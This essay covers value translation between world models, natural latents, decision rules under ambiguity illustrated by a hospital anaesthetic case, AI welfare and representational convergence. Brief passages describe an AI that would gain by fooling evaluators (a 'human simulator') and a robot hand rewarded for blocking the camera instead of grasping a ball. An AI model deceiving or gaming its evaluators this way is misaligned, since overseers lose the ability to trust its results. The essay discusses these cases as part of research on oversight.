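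The AI should aim for what the person values, not the person's estimate of it. Using the person's model to do this makes the AI's predictions worse, but the AI's own model may lack the variables the person cares about, such as the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth thinks other concepts are easier to carry over. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree reveals something about the rest, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

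Abram Demski doubts that finding the most faithful translation is the right goal. His follow-up to Wentworth, also called *The Pointers Problem*, uses the example of depression. Many people treat depression as a single hidden cause of problems such as low mood and poor sleep, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI understands these problems and how they interact but has no variable for depression. It shouldn't fall back on the cruder human model, and it certainly shouldn't settle for convincing people that their depression is gone.

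Demski would start from the point of view of the person who wants help. You might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed you are better than you can, even if you couldn't follow her theory. Similarly, an AI should use a model that you would trust to estimate what you care about accurately. It should aim for the truth rather than your own estimate, because an AI that tried to match your estimate would gain by fooling you. Researchers call that kind of AI a human simulator, as opposed to a direct translator.

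On this account, the choice of translation itself depends on the person's preferences. Demski describes people who base their whole morality on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors and then learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep their rules against lying and murder as they are, drop every value they used to justify by appeal to ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. A formula that compares two models can't settle this, and they may not trust their own first reaction either. Demski would want the AI to handle such a change in the way people would endorse on reflection.

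In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth answers that a general method for matching concepts probably exists, as long as it can report an error when there is no match. Wentworth accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, because people most need to think about what they want in the cases where the method reports an error.

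Demski's proposal doesn't resolve the dispute over the anaesthetic, though. If a program reports no pain under the cheap drug, staff who believe N will think it tracks the truth, while staff who believe F will think it fails to detect agony.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy suggests building the translation into the hypotheses. The designer writes a loose model that contains the things the person cares about but leaves most of how those things behave unspecified. Every hypothesis the agent considers then comes with a map from its states into this model, so each has a utility function from the start. This would stop the hospital from translating agony as peace, because N would map a patient on the cheap drug to "no pain" and F would map the same patient to "pain". The agent would still need a probability for F, and Kosoy leaves open how well such an agent can learn when observation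 can't distinguish its hypotheses.

### Learning values from people who misjudge what happened

People often reveal their values when they judge things they have misunderstood. In an early experiment in training an AI on human feedback, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what evaluators believe they have seen. If an evaluator approved because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, the AI should learn that she wants it to grasp the ball.

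They assume that a person values an event by adding up its features. Let w_i be the weight she gives to feature *i*, let b_i be how strongly she believes the feature is present, and let t_i be how strongly it really is present. Then

her score = Σ_i w_i · b_i

true value = Σ_i w_i · t_i

Given her scores and beliefs, the AI can try to solve the first equation for her weights and then use them in the second.

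Suppose she reviews code that runs correctly but has a security hole she misses. She gives it a 3, so the weight of correct code is 3. The AI can't learn from this score how much she minds security holes, and could even conclude that she likes them. She then reviews another piece of working code, spots a security hole and gives it −7, so the weight of a hole must be −10. The AI can now infer that the first piece of code was also worth −7 to her, although she gave it a 3.

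Lang and Forré prove exactly how much remains unknown. Suppose we change her weights by amounts d_i that would leave all her scores the same:

Σ_i d_i · b_i(o) = 0 for every observation *o* that she judges

We can't tell from her scores whether the change is correct, but it alters the value of an event by Σ_i d_i · t_i. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all such alterations, except those that prior knowledge of her values rules out. No ambiguity remains if every possible combination of true features is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed in at some point.

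A reviewer on the ward who believes that every quiet patient is comfortable can still show how much she minds pain when she scores an operation in which the patient screamed. An AI could work out from this that a forgotten agony would be terrible by her standards, even if she has never believed that one occurred. This is an advantage over copying her scores. But the AI also has to know t_i, which here means which quiet patients felt pain, and N and F disagree about that.

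Nobody could list a real evaluator's beliefs and concepts exactly. Lang and Forré show that an AI can use a richer set of features instead, if a single linear map turns them into the evaluator's features, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. The richer set leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own features. Lang and Forré suggest taking the richer set from the internals of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

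### Concepts that every model must contain

None of this guarantees that a good translation exists. *Natural Latents*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, gives conditions under which one must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two parts of the observations, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observations. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own latent variable. Alice wants to be sure she can compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

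There are two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias, for example, the early rolls help to predict the later ones only by revealing the bias.
- Redundancy: one can compute the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame reveals its colour.

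A natural latent satisfies both. The central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but there is a short argument for latents with separate values. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix a value *m* of M, and let *p* be the probability, given *m*, that R has a certain value *r*. Given *m*, the two parts of the observations are independent, so

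p = P(f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) · P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = p²

The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. So once we know *m*, each value of R is either certain or impossible, which means M determines R.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ because it explains their connection. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, which gives her the guarantee. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

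Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice can compute her latent from whatever Bob chooses, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and that is redundancy. Her latent mediates by assumption. (Without this assumption she could use a constant, which anyone can compute from anything but which explains nothing.)

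Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With two parts, the uncertainty that remains about R once M is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med and ε_red are the errors in mediation and redundancy.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias explains all the dependence between the batches, so ε_med is zero. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell the median of the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.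 The uncertainty comes almost entirely from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is uncertain for roughly 6 per cent of the possible coins, by up to about one bit each.

Temperature is another natural latent, at least approximately. One can estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any reasonably large chunk of it, and distant chunks are roughly independent given the temperature. This solves much of the problem for de Blanc's agent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two distant parts of the gas and explains why they match, it must contain something that determines the temperature, even if it doesn't represent atoms.

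The same reasoning applies to neural networks. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a case in which Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them just as well with a large network that nobody understands. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that explains the dependence between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that activity must encode the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that separately trained networks tend to form similar representations, which would make translation easier in practice.

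The theorem applies only where a natural latent exists. Many pairs of observations have none, because an exact one requires the two parts to be independent given something that each part alone determines. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree completely about X₁ and X₂. People usually adopt a new model because it predicts something better than the old one did, so they have to look for natural latents in the areas where the old model was already right. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't specify what it is.

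### Pain that leaves no trace in either part

Let X₁ be the chart from an operation and X₂ an interview with the patient the next day. Suppose the cheap drug leaves half its patients in agony, but their charts and interviews look no different from the other patients'. Nobody can determine a patient's pain from either document, so redundancy fails by a full bit, compared with 0.058 bits for Carol's coin. Alice's model may include each patient's pain, but Bob can match all her predictions by using the chart as his latent, and no function of the chart reveals which patients suffered.

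Even a smaller error could matter, because bits measure our uncertainty about pain rather than its severity. If only one patient in a hundred felt the operation, the charts would leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each patient's pain. But if feeling the operation were as bad as spending 1,000 units, the expected harm per patient would be 10 units, twice the extra cost of the more expensive drug.

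In N and F themselves, the drug affects everyone in the same way, and the theorem fails to help for a different reason. Suppose both documents record which drug the patient received. A reader can then work out from either document which patients felt pain according to N and which did according to F, so both versions of pain are redundant. Any model that explains the connection between the documents, including one made of nerve cells, therefore determines both versions. The staff can translate "pain" into the program's terms in either way. One translation gives the cheap drug a utility of 0 and the other gives it −100, and the theorem provides no reason to prefer either.

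### Widening what the models have to explain

One might hope to avoid this by adding variables beyond the charts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a more general account of how to choose latent variables, allows such additions. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label matches any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so material that several questions share belongs in its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that if two libraries of notebooks come close enough to this ideal, they will contain roughly the same concepts.

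Demski notes that the questions can be about variables people already believe in, even ones they can't observe, so the hospital could add "Was this patient in pain?" to the list. But the theorem compares two ways of organising the same probabilities, so Alice and Bob would first have to agree on how likely pain is. A believer in N and a believer in F don't agree on that.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Perfect condensation also requires a form of redundancy, in that any one of the variables a latent helps to explain must be enough to determine that latent. If the patient's pain is a latent that helps to explain her chart, then the chart alone must be enough to determine her pain.

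Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, would like less artificial examples of data that meet the conditions of the stronger theorems. In one simple example, an observer sees only combinations of rolls from several dice of unknown bias. For a random walk, Eisenstat doesn't expect the latent variables of two good models to match one to one, but does expect a few latents in one model to determine each latent in the other. That would be enough to translate a utility function, since the function could take several of the new model's variables as input.

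### The best reply

A defender of translation can answer that a translation only has to identify what pain is. Whether a particular patient is in pain is a separate question, and the new model may be more accurate on it than the old one was.

In people who are awake, pain affects the face, the voice and what they say about it afterwards. A model that explains why these signs occur together has to contain something that determines whether the person is in pain, to the extent that each sign reveals it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are probably structures that combine several natural latents, and pain could well be such a structure. The staff could look for the pattern of nerve activity that plays this role in the program's model of awake patients, then check whether it also occurs under the cheap drug. If the program has learned from brain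 recordings as well as charts, this would give the staff evidence about F that no chart contains.

This is a good answer, and doctors reason in a similar way when they use what they know about patients who can speak to treat patients who can't. The problem becomes one of extrapolation rather than a missing guarantee. But more than one pattern may fit. Suppose that in awake patients an injury always produces activity in the brain's sensory areas, and that this activity always spreads to other areas, including those that store memories. The staff could identify pain with the activity in the sensory areas or with activity that spreads. In awake patients either one determines the other, so both explain faces and voices equally well, and both count as natural latents if one does. Under the cheap drug, the sensory areas are active but the activity doesn't spread, so the first translation gives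 the operation a utility of −100 and the second gives it 0.

Demski would ask the staff which translation they endorse after learning everything the program can teach them about the brain. They might settle the question by deciding that a pain needn't be remembered to matter, then looking for evidence on whether it needs to spread beyond the sensory areas. If they remain unsure, they can give each translation a probability and apply the usual 5 per cent threshold to the chance that activity in the sensory areas is enough for pain.

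## The view that an agent should act on all the models that remain

A hospital may still have more than one model left after it has run every test it can afford, compared its models for simplicity and agreed on what it means by pain. Supporters of the fifth view think it should then work out how each option would turn out under every remaining model and choose an option on that basis, rather than keep trying to pick one model.

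Their main argument is that any other approach assumes more knowledge than the hospital has. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Manski argues that researchers who want a single answer can always get one by assuming more, or by switching to a question that can be answered with the data they have. He would rather give planners a wide but credible interval and a rule for acting on it.

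### Four rules for one trial

In the trial from the section on harm, 50 per cent of patients survive on the old drug and 60 per cent on the new one, and the share *h* whom the new drug kills could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Suppose the hospital counts a death it causes as 1.4 times as bad as a failure to save someone, so L = 1.4. The value of switching, compared with 0 for keeping the old drug, is then

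V = 0.10 − 0.4·h

This lies between −0.06 and 0.10. Switching is better if the new drug kills fewer than 25 of every 100 patients, and the trial can't show whether it does.

One option is to put a probability distribution on *h* and maximise expected value. If every value from 0 to 0.4 is equally likely, the average is 0.2, switching is worth +0.02, and the hospital should switch. But the result depends on which quantity the hospital treats as uniformly distributed. If it instead chooses the number of patients the new drug kills for each one it saves, which ranges from 0 to 0.8, the average *h* is about 0.10 and switching is worth about 0.06, three times as much. A hospital that is more suspicious of the new drug, with an average *h* of 0.3, gets −0.02 and keeps the old drug. The trial results don't favour any of these priors over the others.

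People often behave as if they had no single prior. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether red or black wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because if that probability were below one half, the probability of drawing black would be above it.

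Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that does explain it in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). The agent has a credal set *C* and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it:

choose *a* to maximise min_{P ∈ C} E_P[u(a)]

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preference. The standard theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. They require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every state of the world. If *C* contains every distribution over the possible values of *h*, the lowest value of switching is −0.06, and the hospital keeps the old drug. If *C* contains only distributions whose average is at most 0.2, the lowest value is +0.02, and the hospital switches.

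The statistician Leonard Savage suggested another rule in 1951, which is to choose the act with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of an act under a model is how much worse it does than the best act under that model. The hospital's regret could be as high as 0.06 if it switches (when *h* is 0.4) and 0.10 if it keeps the old drug (when *h* is 0), so under this rule it switches. Manski favours the rule because an act with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whichever model is true.

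Finally, the hospital can rank two options only when one is at least as good as the other under every model. *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* studies such incomplete rankings and applies them to Project STAR, an American experiment on class sizes.

| Rule | Switching | Keeping the old drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, every *h* equally likely | +0.02 | 0 | Switch |
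| Worst case | −0.06 | 0 | Keep |
| Largest regret | 0.06 | 0.10 | Switch |
| Better under every model | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0 | None |

If L were 1.2, switching would be worth at least 0.02 under every model, so all four rules would recommend it. When the models disagree about which act is better, the rules may disagree too, and *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) concludes that a choice can then be optimal only relative to a rule.

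The even prior and the regret rule agree in the table because both depend on the midpoint of the interval. With two options, switching has the smaller maximum regret when the most the agent could gain by switching exceeds the most it could lose, which happens when the midpoint is above zero. The midpoint is also the average under the even prior. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, similarly prove that an agent minimising its maximum regret should treat a patient when the midpoint of the bounds on her chance of benefiting exceeds a threshold. In these cases, an agent that uses regret to avoid choosing a prior therefore acts as if it had chosen one centred on the midpoint.

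### Giving each drug to some of the patients

This changes if the hospital can give the new drug to a randomly chosen share δ of its patients. If *h* is 0, its regret is 0.10 for each patient who stays on the old drug, and if *h* is 0.4, its regret is 0.06 for each patient who gets the new one. Its maximum regret is the larger of 0.10·(1 − δ) and 0.06·δ, which is smallest when the two are equal:

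δ = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.06) = 0.625

By giving 62.5 per cent of its patients the new drug, the hospital reduces its maximum regret from 0.06 to 0.0375. An agent with a single prior would never need to split the patients to maximise expected value.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, defends such splitting with an imaginary disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and it kills anyone who doesn't get the right treatment. One of two candidate treatments works, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half are certain to live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy, but an investor who feared losing everything would split her money similarly.

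Many people object that the agency would be treating equals unequally. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, as in a draft lottery or a random tax audit. This answers the charge of favouritism, but someone who gets the wrong treatment may still resent being used to limit the agency's regret.

For the anaesthetic, the hospital's regret is 95 if it uses the cheap drug and F is true, and 5 if it uses the more expensive drug and N is true. To minimise its maximum regret, it should give the more expensive drug to 95 per cent of its patients. But suppose the two neighbouring hospitals, with credences of 4 and 6 per cent in F, merge and agree only that the right credence is somewhere in that range. The cheap drug is 1 unit worse in expectation than the other drug at 6 per cent, and 1 unit better at 4 per cent. The merged hospital therefore minimises its maximum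 regret by giving each drug to half its patients. Under the worst-case rule, it would give everyone the more expensive drug.

Splitting becomes more complicated when a trial is too small to reveal even the survival rates. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) derives a rule that randomises only when the identified set is wide compared with the sampling error. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) consider a government that must judge a policy from its estimated effects in other countries. If the effect could differ from that in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret, and they can recommend quite different shares of the population to treat for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues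 propose the rule that randomises least often, because officials may dislike giving a policy to only part of the population.

### What more evidence is worth

An agent with a prior can calculate what a new dataset *D* is worth before collecting it. The value is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the data, minus that of choosing now:

Σ_D P(D) · max_a E[u | a, D] − max_a E[u | a]

The difference is zero if all the remaining models give *D* the same probability, because the same act then stays best whatever the data are. So once the trial has determined the two survival rates, enlarging it has no value to the hospital.

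With the even prior, learning *h* would be worth about 0.011 per patient, or roughly one life saved per hundred patients. A hospital that knew *h* could switch only when *h* was below 0.25, for an expected value of about 0.031, compared with 0.02 from switching now. The blood test from the earlier example would be worth more, because giving the new drug only to patients who test positive gains at least 0.33 per patient under every model. A marker unrelated to how patients respond would be worth nothing.

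Agents who disagree about what to do can still agree about what to investigate. Suppose a perfect version of the forearm test could reveal whether F is true. A hospital with a credence of 4 per cent in F uses the cheap drug and expects to lose 4 units per operation. After the test, it would pay 5 units only if F were true, an expected cost of 0.2 units, so the test is worth 3.8 units per operation. The test is worth 4.7 units per operation to its neighbour, which has a credence of 6 per cent and buys the more expensive drug, so both hospitals should be willing to help pay for it.

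Opocher's *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) studies a related choice between measuring a hidden trait more accurately and recruiting more people. It uses an experiment in rural India that gave cash to small entrepreneurs, whose neighbours had ranked their business skills. Using the rankings to decide who got cash improved welfare by a few per cent. But with a small budget, Opocher found it better to ask two neighbours about each entrepreneur instead of five and spend the savings on a larger sample. Opocher assumes that the data identify the effects of treatment, so a larger sample is useful, whereas in the drug trial only the new measurement could help.

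An agent that expects better evidence also has reason to keep its options open. Suppose a supplier will cut the extra cost of the more expensive anaesthetic from 5 units per operation to 4 if the hospital signs for ten years. For each operation it performs per year, a hospital with a credence of 6 per cent would pay 40 units over ten years with the contract and 50 without it. But if the forearm test will settle the question after one year, buying year by year costs 5 units in the first year and an expected 0.3 (6 per cent of 5) in each of the next nine, a total of 7.7. The hospital should therefore refuse the discount if it expects the test and accept it if there will be no such test.

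Manski suggests that splitting patients can itself supply evidence. In one of his examples, a school district offers pupils a summer course before high school. At first, nobody knows how many of the four grades these pupils will complete, so the district gives the course to 32.5 per cent of them. As results arrive each year, the interval narrows, and the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent. This approach, which Manski calls adaptive diversification, works because the missing facts become observable within four years. A hospital that gives 62.5 per cent of its patients the new drug only repeats its trial, so the share never changes.

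### Using the rules on real data

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) develops methods for finding such policies when patients differ. Under its formulas, if survival on the old drug is 50 per cent and L = 1.4, a new drug needs a survival rate of about 64 per cent to satisfy the worst-case rule, but only about 58 per cent to satisfy the regret rule.

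Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the methods to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. In data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, the procedure raised deaths within thirty days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, but it may lead to life-saving treatment for some. They varied L from 0.5 to 2. A policy that used the catheter on almost nobody could fail to help up to 25 per cent of patients, and one that used it on almost everybody could harm up to 30 per cent. As L rose, both rules recommended the catheter for fewer patients, but the regret rule was less extreme. Because doctors had not assigned the catheter at random, these results rely on the assumption that the data include everything that affected both its use and survival.

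A small change in values can matter as much as the rule. Zhang and colleagues used survey data on 8,319 Americans with retirement accounts to study who should hold one through an employer, with self-reported health as the outcome. When they set the loss to someone who doesn't benefit at a third of the gain to someone who does, their method recommended an employer's account for about 80 per cent of people. When they raised the loss to about 43 per cent of the gain, it recommended one for only 50 per cent.

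Planning for the worst case improves the worst-case outcome, though not always by much. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) reports one set of simulations in which three methods that maximise an estimated lower bound had average worst-case values of 2.85 to 2.87. A method that doesn't maximise such a bound reached 2.80, and the best possible value was 2.88.

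An agent could also avoid the problem by caring only about quantities that the data identify. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows that such an agent can take more account of what would have happened under other options when it has at least three. For example, a judge deciding whether to release, supervise or detain a defendant can assign a penalty to detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, and data can identify the expected penalty under standard assumptions. But data can't identify the expected value of an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on what the same defendant would do both if released and if supervised. The hospital has only two options, so it could avoid the ambiguity only by setting L at 1.

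### Animals and machines that may feel

We can get an interval from a trial, but we have nothing comparable for a crab or a chatbot. If we allow every theory of consciousness, the credence that it suffers could be almost any value. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a way to act without agreeing on a figure. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls an animal or a system a sentience candidate if the evidence establishes a realistic possibility that it is sentient and is rich enough to help people design precautions. Birch argues that society should then take precautions in proportion to the risk, and would ask panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge what is proportionate.

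Britain has already taken a similar approach. In 2021 Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence for sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the government, and Parliament included these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. This approach is much less demanding than a worst-case rule, which would require people to protect anything that might conceivably suffer, including plants.

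Robert Long, Jeff Sebo, Birch and others extended the argument to AI in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness or interests, and prepare policies. They also warn against diverting care from people and animals to machines that feel nothing.

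Among the large developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done the most to allow for the possibility that its models matter morally. In 2025 it began a research programme on model welfare and let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. It said it was highly uncertain about whether the models matter morally and presented the change as an easy precaution. It also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. This makes sense for a company that expects to learn more, because storing the weights is cheap and deleting them would be permanent.

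Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in the same year that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. This would protect users from false beliefs and emotional dependence. But if such a system did feel something, removing the signs of consciousness would make it as quiet as the patients on the cheap anaesthetic.

Precautions of this kind assume that people know which option could harm the model. Suppose ending an abusive conversation does 0.01 units of harm and spares the model 1 unit of distress if it has feelings. If that distress were the only other risk, a credence above 1 per cent in it would justify ending the conversation. But the model might instead suffer just as much from being cut off. If that possibility is included, doing nothing has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret, because it avoids the 0.01 units of harm. Letting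 the model decide helps if its choices reflect its welfare, but observers can't easily check whether they do.

### Who draws the set

Arithmetic sets the limits on *h* in the drug trial, but usually somebody has to choose them. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, want to cap the share of treated patients who get no benefit, using data in which unmeasured factors may have influenced who got treatment. They must assume a limit on how strong that influence was. To choose a plausible limit, they remove a measured factor from the analysis, see how much the odds of treatment change, and suppose that the unmeasured factors matter about as much. This is a sensible check, but an unmeasured factor could be stronger than all the measured ones.

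The choice matters even more when a model on the list implies something terrible. A hospital that applies the regret rule to N and F gives the more expensive drug to 95 per cent of its patients, whether F has an even chance of being true or one chance in a million. If a felt operation were as bad as spending 10,000 units, the share would be 99.95 per cent. Anyone who could get a horrifying enough model onto the list could control the hospital's budget. An agent that maximises expected value is harder to exploit. If F had one chance in a million of being true, a felt operation would have to be worse than spending 5 million units before the agent chose the more expensive drug. But someone could still exploit the agent by increasing the claimed harm faster than its credence falls.

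The hospital could ignore models with a credence below, say, one in a thousand. But if F were split into a hundred variants, each with a credence of 0.06 per cent, the hospital would ignore them all, even though together they give a 6 per cent chance that patients are in agony. The limit should therefore apply to the claim that patients suffer, not to each model that implies it. Any limit also requires at least rough credences, which many supporters of this view had hoped to do without.

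### Paralysis and changes of mind

An agent that refuses to rank its options still has to act. The economist Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that it should keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution in its set. In the trial, the worst-case rule has the same effect. A hospital that uses the drug with 50 per cent survival won't switch to the better one at L = 1.4, and a hospital that already uses the better drug won't switch back, because switching back would be worth between −0.14 and −0.30. Two hospitals with the same evidence and values would keep having different death rates because they started with different drugs. Under the regret rule, both would choose the better drug if they had to give all their patients the same one.

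Judging whole strategies doesn't remove the difficulty. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of partially identified problems, no strategy can be rejected on the grounds that another does at least as well under every model and better under some. Even a strategy of adopting a policy only when the evidence for it looks bad passes this test.

The regret rule does give an answer, but irrelevant options can change it. Suppose a third drug becomes available that is worth −0.20 if *h* is 0 and 0.08 if *h* is 0.4. The maximum regret of switching to the new drug becomes 0.14, because the third drug is better by that much if *h* is 0.4. The maximum regret of keeping the old drug is still 0.10, and the third drug's is 0.30. So under the rule, a hospital that must treat everyone alike goes back to the old drug because of a third drug it would never use. Supporters can reply that regret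 depends on what else one could have done, but it is odd for a patient's treatment to depend on the other options in this way.

The worst-case rule can also make an agent avoid free information. Suppose an agent has no idea whether N or F is true and holds a bet that pays 10 units if a fair coin lands heads. The bet is worth 5 units to her. A scientist who knows the truth about the drug and has seen the coin offers to tell her whether "heads" and "F is true" are both true or both false. If the scientist says yes, the coin landed heads exactly if F is true, and if the scientist says no, it landed heads exactly if N is true. Either way, her probability for heads could then be anything from 0 to 1, so in the worst case the bet is worth nothing. She would therefore pay almost 5 units not to hear the answer.

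She could avoid this by choosing a plan before any evidence arrives and sticking to it. But Montiel Olea and colleagues show that an agent who uses the worst-case rule to choose a plan in advance typically keeps the status quo whatever the data are. Before the trial, the new drug might be worse than the old one, and a finite trial might wrongly make it look better, so any plan that sometimes switches has a worse worst case than one that never does. At L = 1.2, a hospital that planned this way would have to ignore a result that showed the new drug to be better under every remaining model. An agent that starts with a single prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem has neither problem, which is a good reason to choose a prior even when the evidence doesn't favour one.

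## Whether trained systems arrive at the same hidden variables

The hospital's difficulties would shrink if all good predictors learned the same hidden variables. Any program that predicted patients well, even one that models only nerve cells, would then contain something that corresponds to pain, and programs that predict equally well would rarely disagree about who suffers. If each program instead develops its own hidden variables, the staff can infer little about what it represents from how well it predicts, and they need a new translation for every program they buy. Natural latents guarantee agreement only where they exist, and the recovery theorems guarantee it only where their assumptions hold, so researchers have also studied what networks learn in practice.

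### Geometry, concepts and facts

Two networks may match in three ways, none of which guarantees the others. They may have similar geometry, meaning that they treat the same cases as alike. They may share a concept, so that something inside each of them corresponds to pain. They may also agree about particular facts, such as whether a given patient is in pain.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, which one can picture as a point in space. Suppose two networks represent four patients like this:

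| Patient | In pain? | Ward | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Ben | Yes | 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 6) |
| Cal | No | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Dee | No | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |

In the first network, Ann's nearest neighbour is Ben, who is also in pain. In the second, it is Cal, who is on her ward. The networks have different geometry, and no patient has the same nearest neighbour in both. But in both networks the first number shows whether a patient is in pain, and the networks agree about every patient.

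Conversely, programs built on N and F could place their patients at exactly the same points, with those on the cheap drug in a cluster of their own, even though the patients in that cluster feel nothing according to N and are in agony according to F.

Translation between models requires shared concepts. For rival models to be rare, good predictors must also agree about particular facts, including those that leave no trace in the records. Most of the evidence concerns geometry, which is easier to measure than shared concepts or agreement about facts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation.

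### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either will represent it in increasingly similar ways.

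To compare a vision network with a language network, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each item *i*, let A_i be the *k* items whose pictures are closest to its picture in the vision network, and let B_i be the *k* items whose captions are closest to its caption in the language network. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

s = (1/n) · Σ_i |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

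The score is 1 if the networks agree on all the neighbours and 0 if they agree on none, as with the four patients when k = 1. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models had higher scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were also more alike. But the scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

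"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect trained networks to converge on the same representation. Every additional task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The last reason matters because two networks can learn the same mapping from inputs to outputs and still have different internal representations, as the paper acknowledges.

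They also give a proof for an idealised world. A network learns to judge whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time. With enough data, and up to a constant, the similarity it assigns to them becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

This measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities.

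This condition fails for the anaesthetic, because a painful operation and a painless one can produce the same chart. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that separately trained networks of a certain kind learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their two types of data render the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. This result is similarly limited, because it covers what appears in the data and doesn't establish what the networks represent about anything else.

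### Bigger tests and fairer comparisons

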